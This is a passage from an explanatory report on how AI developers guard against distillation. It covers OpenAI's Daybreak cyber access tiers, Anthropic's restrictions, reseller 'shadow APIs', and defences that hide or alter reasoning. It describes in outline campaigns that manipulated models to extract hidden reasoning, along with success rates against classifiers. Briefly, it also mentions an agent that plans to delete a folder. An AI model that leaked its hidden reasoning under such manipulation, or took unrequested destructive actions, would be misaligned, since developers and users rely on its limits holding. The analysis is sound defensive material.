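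GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answers changed with the level of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to demonstrate an attack on a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, or offered safer help. The same model wrote the demonstration for a verified defender but declined to try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for doing so and ran it against a test server. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable.

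The August version separated members into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers for defensive work on general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each combination completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
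|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For these requests, nearly all of the change came from the model's own training and almost none from removing the classifiers. OpenAI chose requests that its general model tends to refuse, so the figures understate what Blue adds to everyday security work. They also measure the model's willingness to help more than its skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse at finding flaws and writing reports on them.

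GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to get it within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

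The rules have since grown more detailed. By the end of November they were as follows:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | standard safeguards | fewer refusals | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
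| GPT-5.6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. An organisation with Red also has to switch on the permissions for particular users or projects. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen password would not be enough to use the model.

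### Passing access on, and keeping no records

OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell their access, relay other people's requests or build the permissions into a product for outside users. Without this rule, one verified company could open the tier to any number of unverified people. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June the company started a partner programme that lets approved security vendors use its models in what they sell. As a licensed exception to the ban, OpenAI now allows partners to bring Blue or Red access into security products, managed services and work for clients. OpenAI then depends on the partner to know who the final users are.

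Some OpenAI customers use zero data retention, which means the company discards their prompts and answers once it has processed a request. Others reach its models through another company's platform. OpenAI can see less of who these customers are and what they are doing, so in April it warned that both groups might face limits on its more permissive models. By November some of this had eased, and Amazon's cloud service offered both tiers for models of the GPT-5.6 generation.

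OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's older safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately, while some serious risks appear only across several. Private Safety Processing addresses this by looking for patterns of misuse across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Projects with zero retention must now set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

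Distillation also tends to be detectable only across many requests. OpenAI presents Private Safety Processing as a defence against misuse, but a similar system could in principle check for copying too. Some signs of copying, such as the network addresses that helped Anthropic trace the February campaigns, can be detected without stored text.

### Anthropic's shorter lists

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number of organisations at about 40. Anthropic's programme was closer to invitation-only, whereas OpenAI let people apply and tried to verify them.

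A short customer list makes supervision easier. A developer with 40 customers can know each one by name, investigate an unusual pattern in an afternoon and ask for an explanation. It also makes copying through fake accounts nearly impossible, because there is no open sign-up page to abuse. The drawback is that almost nobody can buy the model.

With Claude Fable 5, launched in June, Anthropic sorted requests rather than customers. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its announcement, describes a model of the same class as Mythos for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Customers can use the strong model for most work without proving their intentions. The safeguards protect against copying only on the subjects that trigger the switch, so someone collecting dangerous cyber answers gets poorer material, but someone collecting ordinary coding examples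 may be unaffected.

Regional bans are the clearest example of developers restricting customers they don't trust, partly to prevent copying. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by owners based in China or another unsupported region. It said one reason was that such companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation. OpenAI also blocks direct use of its API from China, Russia and Iran, among other places.

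The ownership rule closes the obvious loophole of using a subsidiary in Singapore or California, but it doesn't stop a customer who lies or an individual who opens an account for someone else. Alibaba's 151 million reported exchanges with Claude all took place after Anthropic adopted the rule.

The most restrictive tier has no outside customers. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report from November 2026, describes staff at both companies debating whether to keep future frontier models internal for safety reasons. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It more clearly protects against copying, because outsiders can't distil answers they never receive, though a thief could still take the weights. The developer earns nothing directly from the model but can use it to write code and do research, so it may profit from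 a lead over competitors, who cannot buy access.

### What do trust tiers do against copying?

A trust tier can protect a model in two ways. It reduces the number of accounts that reach the best abilities, and it makes each account harder to replace after a ban. How much the second effect is worth depends on E, the cost of evasion in the copying condition. A simple version is

E = (X ÷ r) × c

where X is the number of exchanges the copier needs, r is the number that an average account completes before the developer bans it, and c is the cost of setting up one account.

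The campaign that Anthropic described in its June letter involved about 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts, or roughly 1,150 exchanges per account. If a fake account costs $10, the accounts cost $250,000 in total, which is less than one cent per exchange. If every account instead needed a real person's identity and a hardware key, at $200 per account, the total would rise to $5 million, or about 17 cents per exchange. A 2,000-token answer from Claude Opus 5.5 costs 4 cents at list price, so the full cost of an exchange would rise from about 5 cents to 21 cents.

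This fourfold increase would deter a copier with little to gain, but not one who expects to save tens of millions of dollars. If the developer detected copying sooner and banned accounts after half as many exchanges, the copier would need twice as many accounts, and E would double to $10 million. Identity checks are therefore most useful to a developer that is already good at spotting copiers.

The $200 is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the developer checks everyone, which Daybreak does not do. A copier who wants Astra's ordinary coding or reasoning answers doesn't need Daybreak approval, because OpenAI sells Astra with standard safeguards to paying customers generally. Daybreak organisations also had Astra to themselves for only a few days, which matters little when Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months. A tier protects the developer's lead only if it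 covers what competitors want to copy and lasts long enough to delay them.

Verifying a customer doesn't show what they will do with the model's answers. A software company might pass every check, use the model for real work and secretly keep its answers as training data. Its large, steady traffic would look normal. Verification does give the developer a name and a signed contract, which make a lawsuit easier and so raise L, the expected legal cost. The threat of a lawsuit deters an established company more than a student who has lent their identity to a reseller.

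Requiring the same checks for fine-tuning or fuller answers would give copiers another obstacle, but a larger number of honest customers would also have to pass the checks.

### How customers get around the restrictions

Resellers already supply access on a large scale. Anthropic's February report describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect. The US agencies' September advisory describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests from Chinese users to American models.

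Many people use such services for ordinary reasons. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", its term for services that use their own credentials to resell access to well-known models in restricted regions, without revealing how they reach the model. The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for other code that used the same addresses, and for any new addresses in that code, and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that used them. Conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers after peer review.

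Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Eleven used freely available software that manages many accounts and spreads requests among them. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether customers were getting the models they had paid for. They checked all 24 combinations of three popular services and eight models. A program called LLMmap sent each one carefully chosen questions and compared the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 looked like a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched it only loosely. When the team tried LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time.

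On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the resellers. Its fingerprint still matched on all three services, so a copier could confirm a teacher model's identity yet collect bad answers. The researchers could not tell what caused the drop.

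The audit is somewhat reassuring for developers because unreliable resellers raise m, the number of tokens a copier must buy for each usable one. If the 11 failures were typical and their answers worthless, m would be 24 ÷ 13, or about 1.8. That would hinder a copier only modestly, and a careful one could reduce m by testing resellers first.

The same results also show that regional refusals work poorly. OpenAI and Google each made three of the eight models, so together they account for 18 of the 24 combinations of model and service. In 15 of those 18, the closest match was a model from the company named on the label, although not always the right model. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched on all three services. The sample is small, and the researchers warn against applying its results to the other 14 services. The models also predate Daybreak's hardware keys, so the audit does not show how well verified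 accounts would resist resale.

### Who gets left out?

Restrictions can also push honest customers to resellers, where their requests provide cover for distillation. Most researchers whose papers were in the audit worked in places such as China, where the official APIs are not on sale, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat their use of resellers as misconduct in itself. High prices and payment problems also drive researchers to resellers.

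Researchers lose out too, because a paper may report that GPT-5 is easy to trick into giving harmful answers when the model tested was in fact a different one. In one test, answers that one of the three services sold as GPT-5-mini scored 0.05 for harmfulness, compared with 0.01 for the official model, though both scores are low. In other tests, the resellers' answers were safer than the official ones. Research into how models can be tricked helps developers find weaknesses in their own products, so excluding the people who do it harms safety as well as fairness.

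Anton Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects the group of excluded customers to grow. Developers restrict models to prevent misuse, and he thinks distillation will lead them to tighten identity checks and base access on a customer's country. He argues that they can hardly recover their research spending if competitors distil each model within six months. Computing power is also scarce, so serving one more customer can mean serving another less. He also expects the US government to use its influence over access in disputes that have nothing to do with AI.

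Leicht describes how a new model might go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to companies that pass demanding checks. Start-ups, ordinary consumers and foreign governments would come last, and many would have to use finished products instead of the API. Being last would slow their businesses and weaken their defences against attackers who have newer tools.

How serious this is depends on whether a slightly older model is good enough. For translating documents or answering customers' emails, it usually is. Security is different, because a defender with last year's model may face an attacker with this year's. Leicht believes economic competition works the same way, but that is more debatable because many companies are still learning to use the models they have.

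Events since Mythos support part of Leicht's forecast. Only a select group gets the most permissive cyber models, and the US government showed that it can interrupt access for everyone when it restricted Fable 5 in June. But Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and OpenAI planned to put Astra on general sale within days. The long queue Leicht describes has not yet formed for general-purpose models in supported countries.

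He proposes removing the reasons for restricting access. Better defences against cyber and biological attacks would make wide release less dangerous, and more data centres would ease the shortage of computing power. US allies could offer American companies favourable terms for building data centres, such as subsidised energy, in exchange for guaranteed access. He also urges developers to deal with distillation soon through monitoring and usage rules, before governments impose cruder measures, though this would require monitoring that works better than it did against Alibaba.

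### Privacy and the power to choose

Checking customers means collecting information about them. An individual who joins Daybreak provides a government ID and accepts monitoring of work that may concern an employer's unpatched weaknesses. Axios reports that Anthropic required business customers of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. This requirement is an obstacle for a bank or hospital that has promised its clients not to share their records.

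Anthropic later planned a softer rule, under which companies with zero-retention policies could keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. This plan and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing suggest that developers can detect some abuse without storing everything themselves. But a developer that cannot read the exchanges has to trust either an automated signal or the customer's own records, and a customer who is copying the model has a strong reason to tamper with records it controls.

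Developers' power to choose who gets access is harder to soften. When OpenAI expanded its programme in April, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The company promised clear, objective criteria and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations clearly contrasted with this approach.

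However, OpenAI's rules leave it plenty of discretion. It considers, among other things, how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity "ecosystem", a standard that favours large and well-known companies. It reserves Red mainly for organisations. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found OpenAI's public explanation in April hard to follow.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in who gets access. Daybreak is a suite of security products as well as an access programme, and some of the vendors that apply to use the models sell their own products for finding and fixing flaws. Nothing in OpenAI's rules suggests that it rejects vendors for being competitors, but a rejected vendor would find it hard to tell whether the decision was made for security or business reasons. Published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and an appeal to someone outside the sales team would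 make that easier.

A selective release can be defensible for a few months while defenders repair their software, because the alternatives also harm people. Releasing a model like Mythos to everyone would have given attackers the same tool as defenders on the same day, and withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws in place. Selective release is harder to defend when the developer's purpose is to slow competitors, because then the excluded customers are harmed mainly for the developer's profit.

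### How much control does the developer keep?

A developer can see a lot when a verified customer uses its API directly, including which person or company is behind the account. It sees less when customers go through a cloud platform, when it retains no customer data, or when a partner serves its own clients. Verifying a reseller misleads the developer about who is using the model, because the name on the account isn't the user's.

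Developers can still change safeguards easily because the weights never leave their computers. OpenAI has adjusted them model by model. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, and API requests to GPT-6.1 Terra have standard safeguards unless an approved customer asks for something else. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so even approved customers will have to switch to another model.

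A developer can easily stop a known customer by closing the account or removing only its special permissions. The person behind the account is harder to stop if they can borrow another identity, and a ban does not stop a laboratory from buying the model's answers from a reseller.

The customer keeps whatever they have saved. This might be thousands of coding examples from an ordinary account, while data from a Red account could include detailed answers to requests that the general model almost always refuses, along with any unknown flaws those answers revealed. A copier could use those answers to train a student model that has some of the same hacking skills but no identity check.

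## What can a developer leave out of the answers it sells?

A developer that cannot tell copiers from other customers can still change what everyone receives. A customer who wants a program repaired needs the corrected code, while a copier also wants the steps that led to it, the probabilities the model assigned to each word, and thousands more examples. The developer can hide the steps, withhold the probabilities, block requests that try to recover either, or alter the text so that a model trained on it learns less.

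### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically show customers the final answer and a short summary of the model's reasoning. The model may need its full reasoning again later in the conversation, so the developer either stores it or gives the customer an encrypted copy to send back with the next request.

The Frontier Model Forum counts the copying of reasoning among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. In Anthropic's test, full traces produced a better coding student model than summaries did, which helps explain the urgency. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's student models also did better with exact traces than with summaries in coding and defensive security work, even after a little reinforcement learning.

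A summary still reveals a good deal. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with student models trained on traces that another model had rebuilt from summaries. The improvement came from the meaning already in the summaries, not from the model that expanded them. After a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, one such student regained the performance it had lost on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

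Those student models had at most 3 billion parameters, and school mathematics is much easier than repairing real software. But the result fits Lambert's view that a student model learns most from its own practice. If he is right, a developer that hides its model's reasoning mainly deprives the student of a head start.

### Limiting token probabilities

A developer can return no probabilities, return only the few highest, or round them. In the earlier example, a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.06. If the developer reports only the top token, the student gets no information about Sydney, the main alternative. If the developer rounds to the nearest tenth, Sydney's figure becomes 0.1, which is two-thirds too high, and anything below 0.05 becomes zero.

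Honest customers use these probabilities too. A company that sorts emails into complaints and enquiries might pass a message to a person whenever the model's probability for its chosen label is below 0.8. The company needs only one probability per email, while someone copying the model wants many for every token. The developer can therefore meet most customers' needs with a single rounded score for the final answer. Withholding probabilities harms customers less than hiding reasoning does, because customers can read the reasoning to find where an argument went wrong, and few use probabilities for that.

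### Anthropic's October results

Copiers have extracted reasoning that developers meant to hide, so developers now also defend hidden reasoning against extraction. 许 describes three layers in the system that Anthropic made public on 12 October 2026.

The first layer controls access to a model's reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit the earlier context of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, a restriction Anthropic calls "preserved thinking". Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

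The second layer is a two-stage classifier that stops extraction attempts. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of harmless requests. That false positive rate is close to the rate for Anthropic's safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

The third layer penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits. On 24 September, Anthropic also resumed charging for requests that a safeguard blocks, if the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. Copiers therefore pay for these failed attempts.

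Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these methods have made the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract "10 to 100 times lower", according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

A large campaign would take about ten times as long at the top of that range as at the bottom. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each had yielded a trace of 2,000 tokens, the campaign would have collected 6 billion tokens daily. A 90% cut would leave 600 million a day, and at that rate it would take about a week to collect the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1. A 99% cut would leave 60 million a day, and collecting the same amount would take more than two months.

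Anthropic can only count extraction that it recognises, so a campaign that looked like ordinary work would be missing from both the old and new figures. A fall in extracted tokens also doesn't measure how much worse the resulting student models are. A copier might keep the most useful tenth of its data, or replace the lost traces with summaries and final answers. A better test would be to train two copies of the same student model, one on what a copier could collect before the change and one on what it could collect after.

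Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, about 850 exchanges per account per day, an account could make about 70 exchanges in two hours. The accounts in Anthropic's June letter averaged 1,150 exchanges each. If Anthropic banned every attacking account that quickly, a copier would need about 16 times as many accounts to collect the same data.

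An attack is hard to spot that quickly because a single request may look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for data analysis "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might send that, so the developer has to compare requests across many accounts.

### OpenAI's September disclosure

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an organised effort to extract the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. Encryption alone was not enough because it stops the customer from reading a stored trace, but the model must still be able to read it.

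OpenAI disrupted the campaign and began strengthening its defences. On 20 November it published a fuller account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes a combination of changes to the models' training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

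That figure covers reasoning from earlier requests. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically written news item, the success rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and the tests used six attacking models.

A copier would choose whichever kind of reasoning was easier to get. That took about two attempts per success against GPT-6 Astra and takes about 110 against GPT-6.2 Astra, if attempts succeed independently of one another. The practical improvement is therefore closer to 60-fold than to the 270-fold calculated from the first pair of figures. This is still large, especially since each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the account. However, OpenAI chose the attacks, and real copiers will look for ones it did not try.

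DoNews also reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week for distillation-related violations. Alibaba's first pool held nearly 5,000 accounts, so OpenAI may be closing the equivalent of one or more such pools every week. Copiers can probably still replace their accounts cheaply, given how many OpenAI bans.

### Can text be made harder to learn from?

Some researchers would rather show the reasoning but change it so that it makes poor training data. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, treat this as a game in which the provider moves first. It publishes altered traces, and the copier then trains the best student it can from them. The provider's problem is

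max over D̃ ∈ B of [ min over H ∈ F of L(H, D̃) ]

where D̃ is the set of altered traces, B contains the alterations the provider allows itself, H is the copier's choice of student and F contains the possible choices. L is the student's error on new problems after training on D̃. The provider does not know which student the copier will use, so it prepares for the one that suffers least.

The set B is included because an alteration that anyone can spot is a poor defence. A copier would discard the damaged traces, and an honest customer would stop trusting them. Hartman and colleagues first consider adding random noise to the model's scores for possible next tokens. If the noise has variance σ² at each of k tokens, the expected distance between the altered and original probabilities is at most k × σ² ÷ 2. The limit for changing 10 tokens is therefore a tenth of the limit for changing 100. The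 actual distance may be smaller, but the limit still gives the provider a reason to change only a few tokens that matter.

Random noise works badly in practice because strong noise produces broken sentences and weak noise often leaves the chosen word unchanged. The researchers instead targeted "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large influence on a model's final answer. Many of these introduce a new plan or point to a possible mistake. Finding them precisely takes a lot of computing, so the team's method, TraceGuard, instead deletes sentences that begin with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", up to a set number per trace. The deletions don't change the model's answer because it has already finished reasoning.

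The team tested TraceGuard with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and students of 1 to 3 billion parameters. One test compared it on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Antidistillation Sampling, an earlier method that alters the probabilities at every token. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 32 traces from each method for how coherent and natural they were.

| Traces | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Rating out of 10 |
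|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66.9% | 20.9% | 9.56 |
| TraceGuard, up to 10 sentences | 66.9% | 18.2% | 7.31 |
| TraceGuard, up to 50 sentences | 66.9% | 15.8% | not rated |
| Antidistillation Sampling, weakest setting | 60.0% | 16.2% | 3.09 |
| Antidistillation Sampling, strongest setting | 46.9% | 14.3% | not rated |

The earlier method is clearly worse for honest customers. Even its weakest setting made the teacher less accurate, and some of its traces turned into repeated characters. Another method, Defensive Output Generation, retrains part of the teacher to write text that students learn poorly from. Hartman and colleagues found its traces very hard to follow, including one that contained the phrase "savings account vertical straight line".

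TraceGuard's advantage is less certain than it appears from the ratings, because the judge rated only its mildest version, which lowered the student's score by less than three points. TraceGuard needed its 50-sentence version to match the earlier method's effect on the student. That version removed about 35% of the text, and nobody rated the readability of what remained.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 50-sentence version lowered the larger student's score from 49.2% to 38.2%. Guessing scores about 25%, so the student lost nearly half its advantage over guessing. The 10-sentence version had almost no effect. Deleting sentences at random did much less damage than deleting the ones TraceGuard chose, which suggests that those sentences matter for training. The method fails on models that don't use such words.

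These experiments also assume a fairly passive copier that trains on whatever it receives. *The Distillation Game*, another paper from 2026, tests student models that give more weight to the most useful examples. On both GSM8K and MATH, these models recovered substantially more ability from defended traces than students in ordinary tests did. Defences that require a lot of computation then lost much of their apparent advantage over one that requires little.

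The low-compute defence, Product-of-Experts, combines the teacher's predictions with those of a small stand-in for the student as the teacher writes. *The Distillation Game* found that the resulting traces are often shorter and sometimes take a different, equally valid route. In one problem, the ordinary trace derived a general formula, while the altered one substituted two numbers and got the answer immediately, which a customer might prefer.

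Nobody has shown that such methods would work against a large laboratory. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a related defence, but its tests did not cover paraphrased traces, larger training budgets or copiers who keep only traces with verified answers, all of which are options for a laboratory. For now, altering text looks like a way to raise a copier's costs, and a developer would be unwise to publish full traces and rely on it to protect them.

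### What honest customers lose

Customers pay for reasoning tokens whether or not they can read them. O'Shei objects that people who run long automated tasks need the reasoning to trace what went wrong. He says it is not always reliable but is often the first sign that a model has stopped following instructions. For example, if an agent writes that it plans to delete a folder to free up space, someone who reads this in time can stop it and avoid having to restore a backup.

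Withholding the model's reasoning matters less when the customer can check the answer another way. A programmer can run tests on new code without knowing how the model wrote it. A lawyer who receives a two-page opinion may have no comparable test, and may want to know which arguments the model considered and rejected. A summary of the reasoning helps, but Hartman and colleagues note that summaries can invent steps or omit important ones.

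Altered reasoning could mislead customers more than hidden reasoning does. TraceGuard removes many of the sentences in which a model hesitates or corrects itself. They are chosen because they add little to the solution, but they can help a reader find mistakes. Without them, shaky reasoning looks more certain than it was. A developer that sold such traces without disclosing the edits would be misrepresenting its product, though disclosure would also warn copiers. It could at least tell customers that traces are edited and keep the editing rules private.

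Anthropic's measures cause smaller but more immediate problems. 许 reports that preserved thinking requires some developers to update their integrations. For instance, a program that trims or rewrites old messages to save money may no longer work. OpenAI has a similar restriction. O’Shei explains that OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed an earlier message if a customer edits that message.

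Wrongly blocked requests cost little. A business that sends a million harmless requests a month would lose fewer than 1,000 to a classifier with a false positive rate below 0.1%. At 4 cents each, roughly the price of a 2,000-token answer from Opus 5.5, those requests would cost less than $40. Interruptions are a bigger problem. If mistakes occurred at random at the full 0.1%, a task with 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. In practice, mistakes probably cluster, so most customers would never see one, while a team that studies how models reason might see many.

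Even with a low false positive rate, a large share of blocked requests can come from honest customers. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt at extraction and the classifier catches every one. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the blocked requests would still come from honest customers. That is a good reason to reserve penalties for repeated attempts, as Anthropic does with its usage limits. Refunding the charge when a customer shows that a block was a mistake would be fairer still.

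Defences also cost the developer money. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by refusing distillers' business, and 许 reports that this business amounts to trillions of tokens. At Opus 5.5's list prices, each trillion would bring in $20 million as output or $4 million as input. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing is easier for a developer, because distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive. It urges other companies to build similar defences, because copiers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

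### Could trusted customers see more?

A developer could give the public only summaries of a model's reasoning and sell the full reasoning to customers who have passed identity checks. A hospital or software company would get the detail it needs, and the developer would know whom to hold responsible for a leak.

No major developer appears to advertise this as a benefit of verification. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers change what a model will help with, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a stronger model. The closest example is the starting date for preserved thinking. The ban on editing context applies to API accounts created after 31 August, so older customers keep some freedom. However, an account's age is a crude measure of trust, and copiers can buy old accounts.

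The amount of reasoning a customer receives may matter more than who the customer is. A verified company that collects 10 million tokens of reasoning a day would need 400 days to match the 4 billion tokens in DeepSeek's set for R1. A large software company could collect far more each day, and anyone who broke into its records would get all the reasoning it had saved. The developer could release full reasoning only for tasks that fail or that the customer disputes. If those made up 1% of tasks, the customer could investigate problems while receiving about a hundredth of the training data. Copiers would have an incentive to dispute more answers, so the developer would need a quota.

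This seems a better compromise than hiding everything from everyone. It would serve the customers who most need an explanation, and the developer could withdraw the privilege without closing their accounts. Small firms and independent researchers would again find it hardest to qualify.

### Control over what the customer receives

All of these measures leave the model on the developer's computers, so the developer can still see how customers use it. The developer can also read the full reasoning it hides from customers, and extraction attempts help reveal accounts that would otherwise look normal.

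The developer can tighten a classifier or shorten its summaries at any time, but improvements in model training don't automatically reach older models. GPT-6 Astra, the weaker of the two models in OpenAI's extraction tests, was still on sale at the end of November. A copier who cannot get reasoning from the newest model may use a slightly older one unless the developer protects or retires that too.

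Blocking a single answer is a milder form of revocation than banning the customer. The customer can keep using the service, so a mistake does less harm and the developer can act sooner on a suspicion.

None of this recovers the final answers and summaries that customers have already bought, or the traces that copiers have already extracted. Alibaba's reported campaign, for example, came before preserved thinking began.

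## Do fine-tuning services earn money without handing over the weights?

Withholding part of a model's output makes it less useful to honest customers as well as to copiers. A fine-tuning service instead offers customers an additional version of the model, adapted to their own work. The provider trains that version and runs it on its own computers, so it can charge for the training and every later request without releasing the weights.

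### How a hosted service works

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts paired with the answers it wants. The provider trains the model on these pairs and stores the resulting model under a private name, which the customer uses to send it requests. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), developers could get strong results with a few dozen examples.

Providers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them, a method called LoRA. One layer of a model might hold a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A provider can keep thousands of these additions and run them all on one copy of the base model. A customer who obtained only an addition could not run it without the base model.

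Reinforcement fine-tuning suits work where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. The customer supplies problems and a scoring rule, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In one common method, the provider subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If two of eight attempts at repairing a program pass the customer's tests and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25. Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock, its service for running AI models, in December 2025, according to *AWS simplifies model customization* (2025).

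Both methods start from a finished model. Amazon Nova Forge, launched the same month, also sells access to checkpoints, which are copies of Amazon's Nova models saved earlier in training. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues in *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* that a finished model is hard to adapt to a new subject. Training it heavily on a company's own documents can also make it lose general skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Forge customers can start from a checkpoint at any of three stages and mix their data with data Amazon has selected, which reduces the forgetting.

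### Who has less reason to copy?

Suppose a manufacturer wants a model that knows its own machines and procedures. It could distil one for $2 million, the cost of the copying project in the earlier example. If a fine-tuning service offers something similar for $500,000 a year, the cost of the cheapest alternative (A in the copying condition) falls to $500,000 for the first year. Copying would take four years to break even, even if the distilled model cost nothing to run and never went out of date.

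A rival developer wants its own model to sell, and a hosted service does not provide one. The service barely changes the rival's A and may give the rival another way to study the teacher.

The customers that AWS advertises belong to the first group. AWS quotes GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer whose adapted Nova 2 Lite model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on a test of function calls and by 16 points on writing new code. Reddit used Forge to replace several content moderation models with one. AWS chose these testimonials, and Sonnet 4.5 is no longer close to Anthropic's best model, but a small model trained on a company's private code would plausibly beat a stronger one that was not trained on it.

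### What Nova Forge charges, and what customers can take away

AWS told CNBC that Nova Forge costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). AWS confirms that there is an annual fee but shows the amount only to customers who log in. Computing and storage can cost extra. The fee also excludes help from Amazon's engineers, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio.

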